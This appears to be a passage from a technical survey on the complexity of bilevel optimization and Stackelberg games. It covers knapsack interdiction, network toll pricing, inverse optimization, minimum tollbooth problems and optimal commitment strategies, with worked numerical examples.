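The leader needs only one whole number θ, because its binary digits can encode the values of all her variables in a logical formula. If she picks θ = 5, the constraint 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ = θ forces a follower with yes-or-no variables to set s₁, s₂, s₃ to 1, 0, 1. The continuous version needed base 3 and a gap between digits, but binary is enough here because the follower has only one way to satisfy the equation.

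With a fixed number of yes-or-no variables, the leader has only a fixed number of designs, such as eight for three variables, and can try them all. The remaining difficulty is predicting the follower's reply to each. The problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete even when the leader has no variables and the only task is to determine its payoff. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with repeated calls to an NP oracle, and it lies between NP and Σ₂ᵖ. In Sugishita and Carvalho's hard example, the follower looks for the assignment that satisfies a formula and is largest when read as a binary number, and the leader's payoff depends only on that number's last digit.

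When the follower has few variables, Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 algorithm finds its best response in polynomial time. Checking a design is then easy, so the problem drops to NP. It remains NP-complete because the leader's own search is still hard. The same drop occurs whenever the follower's problem has a recognizable structure that makes it easy, such as total unimodularity, a property of the constraint coefficients that makes a linear program yield whole-number solutions automatically. The problem of assigning workers to jobs has this property.

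### Three knapsack games

The knapsack problem makes the extra level of difficulty more concrete. In *A Complexity and Approximability Study of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*, Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2013) analyzed three games in which the follower packs a knapsack. In the first, the leader sets its capacity. In the second, she packs some items of her own before the follower fills the remaining space. In the third, she makes some items unavailable to the follower, subject to a limit of her own. All three are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, in both the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

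In a simplified capacity game, the follower packs as much weight as possible and the leader earns 1 for every unit of capacity left empty. The items weigh 1, 2 and 6, and the leader may set any capacity from 2 to 5. The follower can fill a capacity of 2 or 3 exactly, but it can pack only 3 units into a capacity of 4 or 5, so the leader picks 5 and earns 2. If the items weighed 1, 2 and 4, the follower could fill every allowed capacity exactly, and the leader would earn nothing. The leader is therefore looking for a capacity that no subset of the items adds up to, and verifying one requires ruling out every subset.

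Caprara and colleagues reduce from this question, which they call subset sum interval. They credit the result that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to a 2012 paper by Eggermont and Woeginger on moving baskets with ropes and pulleys. Bolte and colleagues later pointed out that the 2012 paper does not state this result and showed how it follows from the paper's intermediate steps.

The three games differ once the numbers are small or the leader will settle for an approximate answer:

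| What the leader does | With small numbers | Approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the capacity | polynomial | none within any constant factor |
| Packs her own items first | polynomial | none within any constant factor |
| Removes items | NP-complete | within any chosen percentage |

The entries on approximation assume that P differs from NP. In the first two games, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to tell whether the leader can get 1 or only 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation. For the removal game, Caprara and colleagues found what they describe as the first approximation scheme for any Σ₂ᵖ-hard optimization problem. Their version assumes that each item's value to the follower equals its weight, and others later dropped this assumption.

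The removal game is easier to approximate because the leader wants to minimize exactly what the follower maximizes. If she can estimate the follower's best total to within 10 percent, she knows her own result to within 10 percent. In the other two games, packings that are almost equally good for the follower can give her very different results, so a small error in estimating the follower's total can lead to a large error in estimating her own.

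### A good design without an exact forecast

Weninger (2026), in *A simple (2+ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction*, uses this directly. He discards items too heavy for the bag and replaces the follower with an imaginary one that may pack fractions of items. The imaginary follower then gets between one and two times as much as the real one. A leader who minimizes the imaginary follower's total therefore leaves the real one with at most twice what it would get under the best design.

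Removing items from the imaginary follower is a much simpler problem. Suppose each unit of weight carries a charge α. An item then contributes its profit minus α times its weight, or zero if that is negative. For a given α, the leader removes the items with the largest total contribution that her budget allows, which is an ordinary knapsack problem. With n items, she only has to try α = 0 and the n ratios of profit to weight. Rounding the profits then makes the running time polynomial but introduces the ε.

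Some cases come close to the factor of 2. Suppose the bag holds 20 and the leader has a budget of 2. One big item has weight 20 and profit 19 and costs 2 to remove. Two small items each have weight 11 and profit 11 and cost 1 to remove. If the leader removes the big item, the real follower can fit only one small item and gets 11. The imaginary follower gets 20, because it can fill the leftover space with part of the other small item. If the leader removes both small items, either follower gets 19. A leader who plans against the imaginary follower therefore removes the small items, and the real follower gets 19 instead of 11.

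Such cases seem rare. On standard benchmarks, Weninger's algorithm came within 0.4 percent of the optimum on average and was over 20 times faster than a leading exact method. Exact solvers also quickly handle many instances with up to 500 items, though they remain unreliable on some, including those in which profit equals weight.

His algorithm never computes the real follower's reply to its chosen removals, which would itself be NP-hard, but its guarantee still applies to that reply. A designer whose interests directly oppose the agent's can therefore sometimes find a nearly optimal design, even though checking a design exactly is intractable in general.

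### How widespread the second level is

Caprara and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the bilevel version of an NP-complete problem will be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, prove a general theorem of this kind. They apply it to 25 classical problems, including the traveling salesman problem, and obtain more than 70 completeness results, some for the third level of the hierarchy. One family of results concerns blocker problems, in which each element has a weight and Alice wants to remove a set of minimum total weight that contains at least one element of every solution Bob could use.

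Grüne and Wulf cite an example from Gerhard Woeginger as evidence that the extra level matters in practice. In 2016, Kurz and Napel challenged the operations research community to solve an optimization problem from voting theory. Its input is very small, but it was still unsolved when Grüne and Wulf wrote. Weninger's experiments suggest the opposite, and a theorem about the worst case is compatible with both.

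### Smooth problems

Whole numbers are not the only source of this difficulty. The hardness result of Bolte and colleagues for polynomial programs already holds when both objectives have degree at most five and the follower chooses real numbers between 0 and 1. Their proof too starts from subset sum interval. The leader's variables are the binary digits of a target S, and the follower chooses a number tᵢ for each item weight qᵢ to minimize

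> Σ tᵢ²(1 − tᵢ)² + (S − Σ qᵢtᵢ)².

This expression is 0 only if every tᵢ is 0 or 1 and the chosen items add up to S. The term tᵢ²(1 − tᵢ)² acts as a whole-number constraint because it is smallest only at 0 and 1. The leader earns whatever value remains after the follower minimizes the expression, so she again looks for a target that no subset reaches.

The leader's digits must also be whole numbers, so the proof adds another follower variable, z, which the leader wants to be 1. If any digit is a fraction, the follower strictly prefers z = 0. If all digits are whole, the follower is indifferent between 0 and 1, and the optimistic rule sets z = 1. Bolte and colleagues note that the proof therefore does not extend to the pessimistic version.

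Even when both objectives are smooth, a small change in x can cause a large change in the leader's result. At any fixed y, the change has only a small effect on either objective, but it can make the follower's best response jump to a distant y. Suppose the follower minimizes (y² − 1)² − xy. The graph has two valleys, near y = −1 and y = 1, and x tilts it. At x = −0.01 the left valley is slightly deeper, and at x = 0.01 the right one is. As x passes through 0, the best response jumps from −1 to 1, and any payoff that depends on y can jump with it.

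Bolte and colleagues prove that minimizing any lower semicontinuous function (roughly, one that takes the lower value wherever it jumps) that is finite on a closed set is equivalent to solving some bilevel program with smooth objectives, no constraints and only three follower variables. Such bilevel programs can therefore be as hard as minimizing any of these functions. If the function f is finite everywhere, one follower variable is enough. By a theorem of Hassler Whitney, there is a smooth function h(x, y) that is 0 exactly when y ≥ f(x). Let the follower minimize h² and the leader minimize y. The follower is then indifferent among all y ≥ f(x) and, under the optimistic rule, chooses the lowest, so the leader ends up minimizing f(x).

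The function f could be the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere. It could also be the Cantor staircase, which climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so an algorithm that follows slopes would get no guidance from it. The theorem describes how general smooth bilevel programs are, but does not give a number of computing steps. Whitney's h need not have an explicit formula, whereas the polynomials in the hardness proof are short.

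It helps to assume that the follower's objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than some minimum rate in every direction. The objective then has a single lowest point, which moves smoothly with x. Much of the work on bilevel methods in machine learning assumes strong convexity. Ordinary convexity is not enough, because it allows flat stretches. For example, a follower that picks w between 0 and 1 to minimize −xw has a convex objective, but w jumps from 0 to 1 as x rises through 0.

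### Does a more capable agent make design harder?

Designing rewards and penalties seems to get harder as the agent becomes more capable, since the design question moves from NP to Σ₂ᵖ when the agent solves integer programs instead of linear programs. The proofs do require an extremely capable agent. In the integer program built from a formula, it must find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, although every known algorithm for that task takes exponential time on some formulas. If the agent instead runs a fixed polynomial-time algorithm that the designer knows, she can check any design of reasonable length by running the algorithm herself. The design question is then back in NP, provided that her own payoff is easy to compute.

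The designer's problem can be hard even if the agent is simple. *A Stackelberg knapsack game with weight control* studies a leader who sets the weights of some items and earns the weight of whichever of those items the follower packs. The paper proves that finding the best weights is NP-hard even when the follower packs greedily, adding items one at a time without looking for the best combination.

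How an agent's capability affects the designer's result, as opposed to her computing time, depends on how their goals relate. If their goals are directly opposed, an agent that falls short of its optimum only helps her, so a guarantee against an exact optimizer also covers every weaker agent with the same options. Otherwise, a weaker agent can be harder to steer. In the ticket example, penalties of 2.01 and 1.01 make solving the customers' problems the best option by a margin of 0.01. An exact optimizer will choose it, but an agent that misjudges its rewards by 1 percent may not.

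The follower with two valleys shows this even more clearly. An exact optimizer moves from −1 to 1 as soon as x is positive. Bolte and colleagues point out that most algorithms for problems with several valleys find only a local minimum or some other point where the slope is zero. An agent that starts at −1 and only moves downhill stays in the left valley until x exceeds about 1.54. To predict what the agent does, the designer has to know its starting point as well as its objective.

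The designer may also be able to run the agent on trial designs. If the agent is an exact optimizer and its best response is unique, she learns that response from each trial, even though she could not compute it herself. She still has to decide which of a vast number of designs to try.

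## Penalties, prices and tolls that change only the agent's objective

In the knapsack games, the leader restricts what the follower can do by removing items or limiting the space. A designer of penalties often cannot remove any of the agent's options and can only penalize some of them. This makes one of the designer's possible aims easy to achieve but leaves others hard.

### Holding down the agent's gain

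Let y list how much the agent does of each activity, r the reward per unit and p the penalty per unit. The agent's best attainable value is

> V(p) = max over y of (r − p)·y.

Like the follower's value in a matrix game, V is a maximum of linear functions, one for each y, and is therefore convex. If the designer only wants V to be low, subject to a budget or other linear limits on p, then any penalties she cannot improve by a small change are optimal. If the agent solves a linear program, she can find optimal penalties with a linear program too.

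V is convex even if the agent makes indivisible choices, because the argument does not depend on which y are available. The designer can work in rounds. In each round, she proposes penalties, computes the agent's best response, adds a linear constraint that limits this response's value, and finds the best penalties under the constraints collected so far. The ellipsoid method, a more careful version of this loop, needs only polynomially many rounds. She has to solve the agent's problem in every round, which may be hard, but the search for penalties adds little further difficulty.

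A small increase in the penalty on an activity lowers V at a rate equal to the amount of that activity the agent currently does, so the agent's choice is the slope of V with its sign reversed. The slope of V, rather than its value, therefore matters to a designer who cares which option the agent picks or how much it pays her. When the agent has finitely many options or solves a linear program, V is piecewise linear, and its slope jumps where the pieces meet.

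### The toll problem

Labbé, Marcotte and Savard formulated the standard example in *A bilevel model of taxation and its application to optimal highway pricing* (1998). A company owns some of the roads in a network and sets tolls on them to maximize its revenue. Drivers then take their cheapest routes.

As an example, suppose a network has a start s, a destination t, and two junctions, a and b. The company owns the west road from s to a and the east road from b to t. Without tolls, each of these costs a driver 1 in time and fuel. The other roads are toll-free. The road from a to b costs 2, s to b costs 5, a to t costs 5, and a direct road from s to t costs 12. A driver can use both toll roads (s–a–b–t, costing 4 plus both tolls), one of them (s–a–t or s–b–t, costing 6 plus one toll), or neither (costing 12). The table shows what happens if the company charges the same toll on both roads and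 the driver breaks ties in the company's favor.

| Toll on each road | Cost using both | Cost using one | Cost using neither | Driver's lowest cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 7 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

As the toll rises, the driver's lowest cost increases at a rate equal to the number of toll roads on the route. That number is 2 up to a toll of 2, 1 from there up to a toll of 6, and 0 above 6. Revenue is the toll times this number, so it climbs to 4 at a toll of 2, drops to 2, climbs to 6 at a toll of 6, and then drops to 0. Setting different tolls on the two roads can't raise more than 6. The driver uses both roads only if neither toll exceeds 2, because each has a free detour, and uses just one only if its toll is at most 6, so revenue is at most 4 in the first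 case and 6 in the second.

Tolls of 2 and 2 are a local optimum, since any small change to either one lowers the revenue. To earn more, the company has to give up the revenue from one of its roads and raise the toll on the other to 6. If it instead wanted to make the trip as expensive as possible with tolls totaling at most 4, tolls of 2 and 2 would be the best choice, and it could reach them by small improvements from any starting tolls.

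Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2005), in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, call this game "almost zero-sum". The driver pays everything the company earns, but also spends time and fuel, which the company does not receive. This difference is enough to make the problem hard.

### Why the company's problem is hard

Once the company has decided which route it wants the driver to take, the best tolls are easy to find. Roch and colleagues' method works along the route, setting each toll as high as the free detours allow, given the tolls already set. Choosing the route is the hard part. Roch and colleagues proved that the toll problem is strongly NP-hard even with a single driver, whether or not the company may also set negative tolls, which pay drivers to use a road.

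*Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate* (Joret, 2008) uses nearly the same reduction from 3-SAT. The driver must cross one stage for each clause, either on a toll-free road with a fixed cost of 2 or on one of three toll roads, one for each literal in the clause. The toll roads have no cost besides the toll. If some assignment makes every clause true, the company can pick one true literal in each clause, charge 2 for its road, and set the other two tolls too high for the driver to use those roads. It then earns 2 per stage, the most it could earn.

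Toll-free shortcuts reduce the tolls the company can collect when the driver's route contains a contradiction. For example, a shortcut leads from the end of the road for "x" in stage 10 to the start of the road for "not x" in stage 50. If the driver's route includes both roads, the driver can use the shortcut to skip the 39 stages between them. The shortcut costs the driver 39, so the company can collect at most 39 in tolls on those stages, instead of 78.

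A shortcut between neighboring stages skips nothing, so it doesn't reduce the company's revenue. Joret therefore arranges the clauses so that contradictory ones are always at least 1/624 of the total number of stages apart. Every contradiction then costs the company a fixed share of its revenue, which makes it NP-hard to get within some constant factor of the optimum. The factor is very close to 1, so Joret's proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that always earns 99.96 percent of the maximum.

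A year later, *Improved Hardness of Approximation for Stackelberg Shortest-Path Pricing* (Briest and Khanna, 2009) ruled out that possibility. It replaced 3-SAT with label cover, a problem in which it is hard to tell whether all the constraints can be satisfied or only a tiny fraction of them. With m stages, the company can earn 2m in the first case and barely more than m in the second. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than half the optimum, unless every problem in NP can be solved in about n^(log n) steps. Assuming that they can't all be solved that quickly is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. *Stackelberg Pricing is Hard to Approximate within 2-ε* (2009) gives the same threshold.

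This construction cannot give a stronger result, because a company that charges 1 on every toll road always earns at least half of the optimum. At that price no shortcut is cheaper than the stages it skips, so the company earns m, and the optimum is at most 2m.

### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

The simplest method charges the same toll everywhere and searches for the toll that earns the most. Its guarantee follows from how the driver's cost changes as that toll rises. The gap is the difference between the driver's cost with prohibitive tolls and with no tolls, which is 12 − 4 = 8 in the example. The company can never earn more than the gap, because the driver will not pay more than 12 in total, and at least 4 of that goes to time and fuel.

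Suppose there are m toll roads and the best uniform toll earns R. At a toll of T, the driver then uses at most R/T toll roads, and never more than m. The driver's cost rises with T at a rate equal to the number of toll roads used. The gap is the total rise from T = 0 until the driver stops using toll roads, so it is at most R(1 + ln m). The best uniform toll therefore earns at least 1/(1 + ln m) of the gap, and so at least that share of the optimum. It is also quick to find, because the number of toll roads used changes at most m times as T rises.

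The algorithm of Roch and colleagues sets different tolls on different roads and guarantees a share of 1/(½ log₂ m + 1). With m = 1,000 toll roads, this is about 17 percent, compared with 13 percent for the uniform toll. The algorithm starts with the route that is cheapest without tolls and finds the best tolls for it. If these tolls earn less than the gap, free detours must be limiting them, so the algorithm builds two new routes that take some of these detours and repeats the process on each.

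In the example, it starts with both toll roads and earns 4. The detours that limit the tolls are the road from s to b and the road from a to t. Each new route takes one of these detours and earns 6, which is optimal here.

Roch and colleagues also showed that no method can guarantee a larger share of the gap. If the direct road in the example cost 10 instead of 12, the gap would be 6, but the company could earn at most 4. That is two-thirds of the gap, exactly the share guaranteed for two toll roads (1/1.5).

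Briest and Khanna left open whether a fast algorithm can beat the logarithmic guarantee. For 1,000 roads, the algorithm guarantees about a sixth, while the hardness proofs do not rule out guarantees of up to a half. They also point out that more customers make pricing harder. When customers with different needs face the same prices, a price that suits one may drive away another, and for some such problems no constant-factor guarantee is possible under standard assumptions.

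### One price can be enough for hardness

Sugishita and Carvalho report from earlier work that the toll problem is easy if the number of toll roads is fixed. For a single driver, this is because the company can try every way to choose one or more toll roads and an order in which to use them. With three toll roads, there are only 15 ways. For each, the company connects the chosen toll roads by the shortest toll-free paths and computes the best tolls for the resulting route.

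This does not extend to pricing in general. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) proved that pricing is NP-complete for an agent that solves a linear program, even if the designer sets a single price between 0 and 1 that affects only one activity, and the agent's options never change. They reuse the follower that decodes a number in base 3. The original construction puts that number in the follower's constraints. Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, in which the limits in the constraints become coefficients in the objective, so the number becomes a price in the dual.

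V is still convex in this single price. A driver facing one toll road either uses it or does not, so V has only one kink. The agent in the hard example can choose among exponentially many amounts of the priced activity, so V has exponentially many kinks, and a different truth assignment can apply in each interval between neighboring kinks. The designer's payoff in this proof depends on other things the agent does, which the price affects only indirectly, rather than on revenue.

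Sugishita and Carvalho proved in 2026 that pricing for agents with indivisible choices is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the designer's and the agent's goals are directly opposed. Their model also requires prices to be whole numbers, so the result does not conflict with the convexity of V.

The proof uses prices to pass the designer's choices to the agent. As in the earlier reduction from logic, the designer wants to set some variables so that the agent cannot make a formula true. For each of her variables s, which is 0 or 1, the agent chooses a copy that is also 0 or 1. If the agent sets the copy to 1, it gains 2 when s = 1 and loses 2 when s = 0. Making the formula true is worth only 1, so the agent always copies correctly. A term in the designer's objective cancels the reward for copying, so her objective depends only on whether the agent can make the formula true.

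If the designer could set s = ½, copying would earn the agent nothing, but the canceling term would still count in her favor. She would do this for every variable, and the proof would fail. With fractional prices and directly opposed goals, V's convexity applies again, and she can find the best prices by solving the agent's problem polynomially many times. The decision version then drops from Σ₂ᵖ to Δ₂ᵖ or below. The extra hardness in the opposed case therefore comes from restricting prices to whole numbers, as with a fine that the designer must impose in full or not at all.

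### Making one chosen behavior optimal

A designer who wants a specific behavior y\* can look for the smallest change in the agent's rewards that makes y\* a best response. This is called inverse optimization. Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, trace it to geophysicists in the 1970s and say it is mainly used to estimate costs from observed choices, such as the routes of experienced drivers, and to design incentives.

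The change p must satisfy (r − p)·y\* ≥ (r − p)·y for every option y. Each of these conditions is linear in p. There may be exponentially many, but anyone who can solve the agent's problem can check them all at once by computing the best response under p and comparing it with y\*. If the response is better, its condition is violated and can be added to those already imposed. Ahuja and Orlin used this idea in *Inverse Optimization* (2001) to prove that the smallest change can be found in polynomial time whenever the agent's problem has a linear objective and can be solved in polynomial time. The result holds whether the size of the change is the sum of the individual changes or the largest of them.

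In the road network, suppose a town wants drivers to take s–a–t, which costs 6, instead of s–a–b–t, which costs 4. The smallest total change that works is 2, which can be a toll on the road from a to b or a subsidy on the road from a to t.

Even when the agent's own problem is NP-hard, this task is not much harder than predicting the agent. Buchheim and Duer report that for agents who solve integer programs, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a change within a given budget exists. If none exists, a short list of alternatives is enough to prove it, because no change within the budget makes y\* at least as attractive as all of them. With n adjustable rewards, n + 1 alternatives are always enough. The problem therefore stays at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas general pricing for such agents reaches the second.

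### Accepting any of several behaviors

The designer can usually accept more than one behavior from the agent. *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions* (2022) defines a partial inverse problem as one in which she lists elements that the agent's solution must contain and elements it must avoid, and accepts any solution that fits. Having more acceptable outcomes can lower the cost of the best design, but it makes that design harder to find because she first has to decide which outcome to aim for.

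Suppose a town wants a truck to pass a weighing station on a particular one-way street, and can raise the cost of any street by any amount. Buchheim and Duer cite a proof by Ley and Merkert that, for shortest paths in directed networks, it can be NP-hard to decide whether any cost change achieves such a goal. When all costs are positive, a cheapest route never visits a junction twice, so tolls can work only if some route passes the station without repeating a junction. If the town knows such a route, it can put a prohibitive toll on every street off that route. But deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so the town may be unable to find a route to encourage, even though it can set any toll and can tell whether a given route is acceptable.

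The assignment problem, in which the agent matches workers to jobs, can also become harder when the designer specifies only part of the matching. The inverse version can be solved in polynomial time, but the partial inverse version is NP-hard if the designer can change each cost only within limits. In an MDP, the same contrast arises between inducing one target policy and inducing any one of many admissible policies.

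Buchheim and Duer let the designer change the agent's constraints as well as its objective. When the agent solves a linear program with equality constraints and nonnegative variables, they can decide in polynomial time whether a fully specified solution can be made optimal. If the designer specifies the value of only one variable, the problem becomes NP-complete. For some cases, they give a fast algorithm when few variables are unspecified.

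The difficulty also depends on the form of the constraints. If the program uses inequalities whose limits the designer can change, the question is NP-complete even when the target is fully specified. The designer then also has to choose which constraints will be tight at the target. In the form with equations, the target determines that the tight nonnegativity constraints are those for variables that equal 0.

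### The fewest tollbooths

Traffic planners face a similar problem with many drivers instead of one agent. Suppose two roads join the same towns. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. Without tolls, everyone takes the second road and needs 60 minutes. An even split would lower the average to 45 minutes, because drivers on the second road would need only 30. A toll on the second road worth 30 minutes of travel time produces this split. This toll equals the total delay that one more driver on that road would impose on the others, and tolls set by this rule minimize average travel time in any network with the usual kinds of delay functions.

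The rule may require a toll on nearly every road, but other tolls can often produce the same flow. The minimum tollbooth problem is to find such tolls on the fewest roads. Once the planner knows the best flow, the conditions on the tolls are linear. All routes in use must have the same total of travel time and tolls, and no unused route may have a lower total. A linear program can therefore minimize the total drivers pay, but it cannot directly minimize the number of booths, because that number jumps by one as soon as a toll rises above zero.

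*New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem* (Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova, 2015) proves that approximating the minimum number of tollbooths within a factor of 1.1377 is NP-hard, even if all drivers share one origin and one destination and delays grow linearly with traffic. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint.

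Each vertex becomes a stretch of the network with two routes, a direct road that costs 3 and a road in three parts that cost 1, 0 and 1. The best flow uses both routes, so tolls must raise the cost of the three-part road from 2 to 3. The planner can do this with one booth charging 1 on the middle part or two booths charging ½ each on the outer parts.

For each edge of the graph, additional roads connect the stretches for its two endpoints. Drivers can take the first part of one stretch, cross over at a cost of ½, and take the last part of the other, for a total of 2.5. The best flow does not use these routes, so tolls must raise their cost to at least 3. A booth on the middle part of a stretch does not affect these routes, so at least one of the two stretches needs booths on its outer parts. The vertices whose stretches have two booths therefore form a vertex cover, and the minimum number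 of booths is the number of vertices plus the size of the smallest cover.

Basu and colleagues found that the problem remains NP-hard even when the best flow uses every road, although they have no hardness-of-approximation result for that case. They considered it because the crossover roads carry no traffic under the best flow, so a planner might close them.

The shape of the network matters more. For series-parallel networks, which are built from single roads by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side, Basu and colleagues' algorithm finds the fewest booths in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of roads. It solves the problem for small pieces and combines the results. The network with the west and east toll roads is not series-parallel, because the road from a to b forms a bridge between two parallel routes. Both of their hardness proofs depend on such bridges.

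These results treat traffic as a fluid that can divide in any proportion. If traffic instead consists of individual vehicles that each take one route, finding the best flow is already NP-hard, according to *The Minimum Tollbooth Problem in Atomic Network Congestion Games with Unsplittable Flows* (2019). On a series-parallel network, a planner who has chosen a flow can still compute the best tolls for it in polynomial time.

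## Optimal commitments and payments in Stackelberg games

Tolls influence drivers by changing what each road costs them. A leader can also influence a follower by committing to how she will act, as a police force does when it sets the probability of a patrol at each site. If both players' options are listed explicitly, she can compute her best commitment in polynomial time for any payoffs.

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) illustrates the value of commitment with a small game. The leader picks the row and the follower picks the column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

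| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which earns her 1 more than Bottom in either column. The follower foresees this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If she can commit to Bottom, the follower plays Right and she gets 3. A non-binding promise to play Bottom would not work, because the follower knows that she would gain by switching to Top once Right had been chosen.

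She does even better by committing to choose the row with a fair coin toss. The follower then expects ½ from either column. If it breaks the tie in her favor and plays Right, she gets 3.5 on average. She can guarantee almost as much by making Bottom slightly more likely than Top. The follower must know the coin's odds but not see the result before choosing. If it did, it would play Left against Top and Right against Bottom, and she would average 2.5.

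### One linear program per response

Let q be the probability that the leader plays Top. The follower's expected payoff is q from Left and 1 − q from Right, so Left is a best response when q is at least ½. The leader then expects 1 + q, which is at most 2, at q = 1. Right is a best response when q is at most ½, and the leader then expects 3 + q, which is at most 3.5, at q = ½. Her best commitment is therefore q = ½, with the follower playing Right.

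Conitzer and Sandholm used the same method for games of any size in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006). For each response b that the follower might give, the leader solves one problem:

> Choose the row probabilities to maximize the leader's expected payoff when the follower plays b,
> subject to no other response giving the follower a higher expected payoff than b.

The objective and the conditions are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program. Some of these programs have no solution, because no commitment makes the follower play an option that is always worse than another. The leader chooses the best solution from the others. Bilevel linear programs with few patterns of optimal response are easy to solve for the same reason.

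Searching a grid of mixtures would be much slower than linear programming. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the number of mixtures whose probabilities are multiples of 1/N grows exponentially with the number of rows. With 20 rows and N = 20, there are about 69 billion such mixtures, whereas 20 linear programs give the exact optimum if the follower has 20 columns.

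Without commitment, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds one in every two-player game, and finding the one that is best for a given player is NP-hard. The leader's problem is therefore easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that a leader who can commit to a randomized strategy gets at least as high a payoff as in any Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her own part of that equilibrium, to which the follower's part is a best response. A leader who has to commit to a single action can do worse, as in matching pennies.

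A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn which mixture to commit to by trying different ones and observing the follower's responses. The possible mixtures divide into flat-sided regions, one for each response. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's algorithm tries random mixtures until it has a point in every region that is not too small, then finds the boundaries by binary search. The number of trials is polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns and the digits of precision, but it also grows as the smallest relevant region shrinks. The method assumes that the follower gives its true best response in each trial, rather than feigning other preferences to get a better commitment later.

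### A follower of unknown type

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower may be one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. The leader could find her best mixed strategy by solving one linear program for each combination of the types' responses, but 20 types with three responses each have about 3.5 billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding this strategy is NP-hard.

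A reduction from the independent set problem shows where the difficulty comes from. An independent set is a set of vertices in a graph, no two of which share an edge, and finding the largest one is NP-hard. In the reduction, the leader picks one of the graph's n vertices, and the follower has n equally likely types, one for each vertex. The follower can reject, which always gives it 1/n, or accept. Accepting gives it 1 if the leader picks the vertex matching its type, −1 if she picks a neighbor of that vertex, and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 1 if the follower accepts and 0 if it rejects.

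A type accepts only if the probability of its own vertex exceeds the total probability of its neighbors by at least 1/n. Two adjacent types can't both accept, because each of their vertices would have to be more likely than the other. If the leader mixes evenly over an independent set of k vertices, all k of those types accept, because each one's own vertex has probability 1/k, which is at least 1/n, and its neighbors have probability 0. The leader's best expected payoff is therefore the size of the largest independent set divided by n. On a path of three vertices, for example, she gets 2/3 by mixing evenly over the two ends.

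This reduction also rules out good approximations. David Zuckerman proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above 0. The leader therefore cannot count on much more than 1/n of her optimum when there are n types. If none of her payoffs is negative, she can get 1/n by planning only for the type that can contribute most to her expected payoff. Letchford and colleagues describe their approximation results in this setting as "mostly negative".

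The problem is easy if the leader has only two rows. As the probability of the first row rises from 0 to 1, a follower type with three responses switches between them at most twice. A thousand such types produce at most 2,000 switching points, and the optimum is at one of these points or at an end of the range. This approach fails in the bilevel programs where the leader sets a single number, because one follower can have exponentially many responses.

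Despite the hardness result, Letchford and colleagues report that Paruchuri and co-workers wrote the problem as an integer program that they could solve much faster than the full set of linear programs. The resulting algorithm is the basis of ARMOR, the system that Los Angeles International Airport uses to randomize road checkpoints and canine patrols.

### Strategies too numerous to list

Suppose a defender can guard 10 of 100 sites. She has about 17 trillion ways to place the guards, so a linear program with one variable for each placement would be too large. But the attacker has only 100 options and cares only about the probability that the chosen site has a guard. She can therefore work with 100 coverage probabilities, each at most 1, that add up to at most 10. She can achieve any such list of probabilities by randomizing over placements, so she can find an optimal commitment by solving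 one small linear program per site.

The shortcut fails if each guard has to follow a fixed round. Suppose 30 guards must protect 90 sites, and each permitted round visits three. The guards can cover every site only if 30 of the permitted rounds together visit each site exactly once. Deciding whether such a selection exists is a standard NP-complete problem. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (2010), Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if rounds visit at most two sites and the guards are interchangeable. It is NP-hard with three sites per round, and also with two if different guards can make different rounds.

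In a game with several moves, a strategy specifies what to do at every decision point, so a follower with two moves at each of 30 points has about a billion strategies. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Extensive-Form Games* (Letchford and Conitzer, 2010) gives an algorithm that avoids listing them when the game is a tree without chance moves. The algorithm works backward from the end of the game and records which pairs of payoffs the leader can bring about from each point.

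Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games*, give an example in which the follower moves first. The follower can end the game, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 1, or let the leader choose which of them gets 2 and which gets 0. Without a commitment, the leader would take the 2 herself, so the follower ends the game. If she commits to choosing each option with equal probability, the follower expects 1 whether or not it ends the game, so under the optimistic rule it lets her choose. The leader then also expects 1.

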